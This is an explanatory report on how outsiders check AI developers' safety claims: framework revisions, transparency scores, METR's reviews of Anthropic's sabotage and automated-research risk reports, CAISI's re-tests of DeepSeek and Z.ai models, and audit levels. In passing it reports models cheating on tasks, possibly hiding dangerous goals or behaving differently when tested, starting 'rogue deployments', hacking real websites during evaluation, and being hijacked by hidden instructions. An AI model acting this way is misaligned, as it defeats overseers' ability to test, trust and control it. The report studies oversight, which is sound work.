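The first version of STREAM does not cover trials with human participants, although McCaslin and colleagues note that many of the same considerations apply. They cite Anthropic's own controlled trial, reported with Claude 4, of how much Claude helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. Such a trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders cannot examine how the developer ran it.

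### When the thresholds change

A developer can set a threshold in advance and later revise the framework that contains it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a given commitment had changed and in which direction.

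For 64% of the material changes, developers did not say what had changed. They did not mention 30% of the changes at all, and for another 34% they named only the commitment or its general subject. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

These findings don't prove that developers hid the changes on purpose. Staff who write a changelog may simply overlook some changes, although this would not by itself explain why weakenings are less visible. Weakening a commitment also doesn't always reduce safety, since a developer may drop a test that is no longer useful. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, which raises the 75% figure. An AI model first classified the changes, and only Zhu checked its work by hand, though the model's results were mostly consistent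 across repeat runs.

Anthropic has avoided the problem in its main framework since version 2.2 by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change. For its separate compliance framework, Anthropic lists the changes across four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. Across the developers Zhu studied, nine files changed but kept the same web address or version label. New York employers caused similar confusion by overwriting old bias audits with new ones.

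California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires them to send each update to the Commission's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither rule requires a list of what changed. A company could therefore explain why it revised its framework without mentioning that it deleted a commitment, and readers would have to find the deletion themselves.

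### More evidence about capability than about risk

Developers also choose which kinds of evidence to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to misuse policies. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

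The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some stricter. The number of companies that prepared their own transparency reports also fell from 14 to seven, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some of the decline in scores does reflect less disclosure, however. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

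The results on testing are more useful than the overall average. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company released the code and prompts needed to rerun it.

| Evidence | Companies that published results, out of 13 | Companies whose results outsiders could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capability | 12 | 2 |
| Tests of risk, published at release | 4 | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

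None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. The index covers models such as o3 and Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced. It measures openness, not accuracy, so a company could score well while publishing false figures.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked for missing test details on a much larger scale. It combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party recorded the necessary settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. Some settings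 may be missing only from the databases, because contributors may not copy every detail from the original document.

Their data also give a rough idea of how much outside checking takes place. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Honest testers can get different scores, but a customer should still be wary of a small benchmark lead that only the developer has measured.

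Developers' public accounts of outside testing, which could make up for missing detail elsewhere, are also thin. Brundage and colleagues described this reporting as "sparse and inconsistent" in January 2026. System cards often refer to outside testers in general terms and give few details of their methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers who don't know who tested a model can't ask the testers what they found or whether they were allowed to publish it.

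### Reasons for leaving things out

Some omissions protect the public, since test details can also serve as instructions for misuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive details or restricting who may read the riskiest reports. Descriptions of elicitation can also help attackers, because a method that gets the best performance from a model in a test may work just as well outside it. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, in which case the test no longer measures what those models can work out for themselves.

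Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Good capability results help sell a model, but publishing its risks could lead people harmed by the model to sue the developer, as Wan and colleagues suggest. Copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and competition discourages them from disclosing their computing power. Staff may also have little time. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often prepare these reports on tight commercial schedules, and one company told Wan's team that it was too busy to take part in the index.

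Safety concerns cannot explain most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Each company left out something that a competitor had published about a version of the same test, apparently without harm. Example questions are more sensitive, but OpenAI had published redacted ones in earlier research. Brundage and colleagues likewise conclude that hazardous information justifies some omissions, but far from all of them.

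Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is a harder case because the model's hacking abilities gave the company good reason for secrecy. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, while the UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk assessment and measured the model's abilities largely with internal methods. Outsiders could not reproduce the evidence for the company's safety claims.

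Their proposed solution is to match the strength of a claim to the number of people who can check it. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require that authors list every safety claim in a paper and assign each to one of three tiers. An invented paper in their proposal contains one claim of each kind:

- **Public:** safety training raised the model's refusal rate on a published set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. The authors release everything needed to repeat the test, and the claim carries full weight.
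- **Controlled:** the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts about weapons. A panel of outside experts examines them in private and publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate.
- **Restricted:** 90 days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents. If no outsider can see the evidence, the authors may mention the claim as background but may not use it to argue that the model is safe to release.

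The proposal would not affect most of the claims customers rely on, because developers publish system cards on their own websites without needing a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of their research papers, but it gives them little reason to change a system card. But a regulator or a large customer could apply the same rule by refusing to accept a claim that a model is below a danger threshold unless someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

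A regulator would also need staff who could judge that evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that existing privacy and consumer agencies lack expertise in AI and so probably couldn't investigate misleading disclosures about training data. It advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can yet verify unless they also set up a way to check them. New York City's consumer agency missed most of the possible problems in bias audits of hiring software, which are much simpler documents.

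## Outside reviews and re-tests of developers' claims

New York's consumer agency struggled with fairly simple audits, but two organisations have the expertise to examine much harder claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, using evidence the public has not seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tested Chinese models itself and compared its results with what the developers published. These are among the few cases where a developer and an outsider have judged the same claim.

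### The first sabotage report, October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not entirely negligible. Anthropic defines sabotage as actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not dependably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

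For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of the risk report, a draft review by one of its own teams, samples of test data and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that the company had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

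One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be doubtful. The company first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had not looked closely enough before METR asked, but nothing suggests that its first answer was a lie.

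Anthropic shared estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR could not directly verify these estimates, so it had to treat them as another self-assessment.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but it thought Anthropic had been too confident that the model could not hide simple reasoning, as opposed to complex plans, and that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad intentions. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

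### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* again rated the risk very low but not negligible. The company argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model was not good enough at long, complicated plans to do much harm unnoticed.

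METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. METR again accepted the overall rating. It also agreed with three of the four supporting arguments, but was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide dangerous goals.

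METR had two main objections. First, it knew of several cases of minor misbehavior by Opus 4.6, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own trials, for instance, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. An assessment that misses small problems may also miss larger ones. Second, models may behave differently when someone is testing them, which limits what both developers and outside reviewers can conclude.

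METR's other objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably detect a worrying new ability. METR preferred tests that the model could clearly pass or fail, with predictions written down beforehand.

Anthropic had also found methodological problems in one of its own experiments, which measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately about the problems and said the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors.

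Anthropic received METR's comments on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March, which allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, although earlier stages might also produce them.

METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use its review of the original. The original is better evidence of how reliable a developer is without outside help, because the revised version already includes the outside reviewer's corrections.

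### A survey of 16 employees, May 2026

The third review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. A model that did most of the work of scientists might advance dangerous technologies, or AI itself, faster than anyone could control. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and rated the risk of catastrophe very low.

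Anthropic's tests no longer settled whether Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that the model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out a model that good. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none thought so.

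METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey questions and on Anthropic's summaries of its follow-up conversations, neither of which the public had seen. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been zero out of 16, even though a 40% chance is not very low.

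The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers. Three said the model was likely to reach the threshold, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

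Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 respondents had misread the question, and two gave answers that were too worrying while two gave answers that were too reassuring. Anthropic's follow-up would have corrected the worrying answers and left the reassuring ones in place.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to "no". It learned of the missing answer only later, in correspondence with Anthropic, which shows how easily a reviewer that sees only a summary of the data can repeat an error.

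METR also thought Anthropic had set its threshold in the wrong place, because progress could become dramatically faster without full automation. This could happen if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of research. Later events give this objection some support. The Next Web reported that by August Anthropic considered its own research significantly faster thanks to Claude, though not yet twice as fast.

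As a result of the review, METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. Rewording could not fix the more serious problems, because Anthropic had already carried out the survey. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

### When the evidence is weak but the conclusion may be right

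METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". From that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public reports that the model was automating a whole field of research.

An exporter can make the same kind of mistake, using the wrong area for a chip but still reaching the correct export category. This doesn't harm the customer who buys that chip, but a customer who then accepts the exporter's next ten classifications without checking is taking a risk. Similarly, METR's verdict gives some reassurance about Opus 4.6, but much less about Anthropic's method for assessing later models.

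METR's agreement with all three overall ratings is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 19 of every 20 current models pose no risk of catastrophe. A developer that rated every model's risk "very low" without testing any of them would be right 95% of the time. That is a made-up figure, but few experts think that most models released so far could cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' verdicts on the reasoning are more informative, because a reviewer would reject an empty argument even if its conclusion was true.

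Some of METR's reassurance rested on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By the time METR finished its review, people had been using the model for months without any sign of the feared effects. That kind of evidence is not available for any new model on its first day. Anthropic had also released the more capable Claude Mythos Preview before the review appeared, and neither the section nor the review applied to it.

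### No outside review in August 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an external review but had not.

Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. The review described the draft's account of misalignment as largely faithful but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported, partly because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have addressed some of them in more detail if it had had more time.

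Anthropic helped readers by publishing criticism of its own report, but this was not independent verification, because Anthropic built the reviewer and controlled what it could access. Readers without special access also found weaknesses. Part of Anthropic's argument was that it would notice if its models behaved very badly. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed three incidents in which its models hacked real websites during an evaluation until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

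Outside review might not have prevented the February report's most serious known error, which was failing to consider contractors who were using models without biological weapons filters. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons and says it lacks expertise in those fields. Even a specialist reviewer could have checked only the safeguards that Anthropic described, and Anthropic did not yet know about the gap.

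### Four companies at once

METR has also tried starting from its own question instead of a developer's report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and supervised AI. METR ran tests, wrote a private report for each company, and agreed with each company on what confidential information it could disclose. It then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

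METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

METR's conclusion sounds more alarming than Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating for sabotage from the same period, but the two are compatible. Anthropic estimated the risk of an eventual catastrophe, while METR asked whether a much smaller first step was possible. A developer that writes its own risk report chooses which of these questions to answer, and the report's reviewers usually have to accept that choice.

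### New tests of two Chinese models

A test score is easier to check than a judgement about catastrophic risk, especially when the developer publishes the model's weights. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figures showed the model to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's tests showed it to be level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

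CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the company's result. It did not find that DeepSeek had invented its scores. Their findings seem to differ mainly because they chose different tests. The table shows some of the percentages CAISI measured.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
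|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |

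DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests, on which its model was furthest behind. A reader who saw only the mathematics and science scores would have thought the model was almost equal to Opus 4.6. DeepSeek may have picked the tests that made its model look good, or its training may have prepared the model better for well-known public tests. The second explanation cannot be complete, since the hacking challenges are public too. CAISI's results do not show what DeepSeek intended.

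To combine the tests into one figure, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 800. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance on the same task and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI then compared the scores with those of earlier American models to work out how many months behind DeepSeek was.

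The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A customer who needs only mathematics would see a much smaller gap. CAISI is an American agency rating a Chinese competitor of American firms, but it reduced the room for bias by committing to its set of tests before it saw the results, a precaution developers could also take.

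The second model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had described the model as the strongest open model on standard coding tests, and as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right. But it found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its unpublished software test. This does not quite refute the second claim, because CAISI gave the models equal limits on how much text they could process rather than comparing them at equal use.

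Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, on safeguards, or on resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and never refused in ten tests that involved developing software attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. A buyer who followed Milgrom's advice and assumed the worst about everything Z.ai left out would have been right to worry about safeguards but too pessimistic about hijacking.

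*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published scores on two hacking tests for its next model, GLM-5.3, and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. CAISI's findings may have encouraged these steps, but the new model's greater hacking ability could explain them equally well.

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release and published a detailed account of its methods. CAISI also tested the safeguards on Anthropic's closed Fable 5 model, but the public heard about those results from Anthropic.

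### How honest testers get different scores

CAISI ran both Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the published scores. Different prompts, tools or computing budgets could have produced quite different results, even if everyone had been honest.

The prompt can affect the results of a re-test. Z.ai recommends an instruction for mathematics questions that tells GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and its level of confidence. CAISI used this instruction and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the instruction would have underrated the model and might have suspected Z.ai of exaggerating.

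A model's score on a long task reflects both the model and its tools, because the model needs software that lets it run commands, open files and track what it has done. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI systems find a common type of website flaw. Two setups of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% and 28%, while GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Semgrep's own system, which guides its models through steps designed for this job, scored 53% to 61%.

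The third source of differences is the computing budget. CAISI's limit for each software-repair task was 500,000 "weighted tokens". It counts the text that a model writes in full, different pieces of text that it reads at 23%, and all the text it processes, including repeats, at 2%. A model that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 1 million different ones and processed 10 million in total would use

200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000

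and would run out before it finished. It would fail under CAISI's limit and might pass with a developer that allowed 1 million. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers' and thinks that prompts, tools and budgets are the likely reasons.

A tester with plenty of money can also run the model many times and take its most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer among 1,000 attempts will almost certainly be right. This was one of METR's objections in October 2025. Anthropic had written that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, but METR thought expensive methods like this might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably.

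The right test settings depend on the question. Someone comparing products needs the same prompt, tools and budget for every model, preferably close to what customers will use. Someone asking whether a model could be dangerous needs to know the most it can do, since an attacker might spend heavily. CAISI tested the capabilities of American models without their external filters, then switched the filters back on to test safeguards. A developer misleads people if it uses results from generous settings to advertise a model and results from limited settings to argue that it is safe.

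Two re-tests cannot show how much developers exaggerate in general. *Evaluation Cards* found that scores from different organisations often disagree, but differences in test settings could cause this. A proper comparison would need many models, matching settings, and a record of whether each developer's score was higher or lower than the outside score. If developers usually reported higher scores on tests where a high score helps sell the model, and lower scores on tests where a high score triggers safeguards, honest differences in method would probably not explain the pattern.

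### Which developers agree to be reviewed

METR's three reviews all concern Anthropic, which invited them, answered dozens of questions and let METR publish its criticisms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews under its agreements with METR, but did not. In response to Anthropic's checks, METR only reworded one minor point that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic trains its models. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to accept such a review.

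When developers choose whether to be reviewed, those who are reviewed can be much more careful than the rest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten developers assess their models carefully and ten carelessly, and that eight of the careful ones and one of the careless ones invite a reviewer. The reviewer would find that eight of the nine developers (89%) were careful, but only two of the 11 unreviewed developers (18%) would be.

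METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar limitation. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR had agreed not to disclose withdrawals. Readers therefore cannot tell whether other companies took part and then withdrew.

Selection bias affects the reviewed documents as well as the companies that agree to review. Anthropic's staff knew that METR would read their sabotage reports and probably wrote them more carefully for that reason. METR still found a miscounted survey answer and prompted a correction about training. Developers that never allow outside review probably make at least as many mistakes of this kind, but no outsider has been able to count them.

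Open models avoid part of the problem, because anyone with enough computing power can test them without asking the developer. CAISI chose to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and neither company could withdraw. But CAISI picked prominent models, so its results may not apply to less well-known ones. CAISI also could not learn from the weights how DeepSeek and Z.ai had reached their conclusions. METR could examine how Anthropic had reached its conclusions only because Anthropic agreed to it.

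## Audits by outside people: access, independence and the right to publish

METR could follow Anthropic's reasoning only as far as Anthropic allowed, and most outside evaluators have been in the same position. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant confidential access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence the work's timing and scope, and what gets published. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said it reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

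In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and brought in embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for an outside organisation and have access close to an employee's. How close is disputed, especially at OpenAI. Nine months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had described what a thorough audit would involve, and their proposal is a useful standard for judging the new arrangements.

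### Why auditors need to see the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft of weights or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the developer's claims are true and how its conduct compares with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

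An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and versions built for particular customers, and the auditor may examine only the best-behaved one. For example, an audit of Anthropic's public product could have found its biological weapons filters working while contractors were using models without them.

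Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still do harm when other software combines many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but guard its model weights badly, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

### Four levels of assurance

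Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the safeguards or paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
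| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, internal safety documents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, internal safety discussions, any relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
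| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The first two levels are mainly for finding mistakes and carelessness. A reader who suspects a developer of lying needs at least the third level. AAL-4 is for cases where even that leaves too much doubt, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

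In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The assurance level affects what an auditor can conclude. An auditor with three weeks of API access might report finding no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A company could advertise either result as "independently audited", so a customer needs to know the level as well as the findings.

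### Following one claim through an audit

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is "below our cyber threshold". Before release, the developer set a warning score of 50% on 200 hacking tasks, and the model scored 42%. The numbers are invented, and the audit in this example is roughly at AAL-2.

The auditor first establishes exactly what the developer is claiming. OpenAI, for example, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, and a model may be below one of them only while its filters are on. The developer therefore has to state the threshold, the model version, the settings and the date. The auditor and developer also agree which results would count against the claim, so that neither can change the standard afterwards.

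Auditors also need access to the right version of the model, which they do not always get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's testing of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, had a similar problem with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's assessment that it still needed to test the final version, and to train it further itself, before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. An auditor can check that customers get the model it examined by comparing statistical patterns in the two versions' answers.

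Auditors next examine the logs. A score of 42% means that the model solved 84 of the 200 tasks. If auditors find that 40 of the failures happened because the test software crashed, the model had only 160 fair attempts and solved 52.5% of them, which is above the warning score. The developer may have reported 42% in good faith. Auditors can also use the logs to find out how many times staff ran the tests and whether they left any results out.

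An auditor can rerun a sample of the tasks to check whether the developer reported its results correctly. If the developer misreported ten of the 200 tasks, a random sample of 40 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The auditor would therefore run each sampled task several times.

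The auditor also writes new tasks, in case the developer's own tests are too easy or cover the wrong skills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run such tests where the developer cannot watch, so that the developer cannot prepare later models for them. Even if the model fails all of 30 new tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its success rate on tasks of that kind is below about 10%. A 5% success rate would be dangerous, because an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

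Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as whether a colleague objected to the warning score or proposed a test that managers dropped. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The auditor would report that the developer's evidence does not support the claim, because the corrected score is above the warning level. Someone must still judge whether the model removes a real obstacle to large attacks before concluding that it is over the threshold. The developer would have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the report would list the changes that would make its findings out of date.

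If the developer had refused, without a good reason, to hand over the logs, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Milgrom's skeptical buyer does the same, but the auditor is better placed because it knows exactly what is missing.

### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes a commitment to independent evaluation but does not explain how the evaluation should work.

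In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outside evaluators to see that evidence, understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic thereby concedes that its own risk reports, which it redacts for the same reasons, are not enough.

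Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies, but that it intends to share details when they matter enough. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

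Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information.
- METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic published that report without an outside review. METR has since reviewed two other parts of it, and published its findings on misalignment on 20 October and on automated research on 5 November.

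### Four assessors at OpenAI

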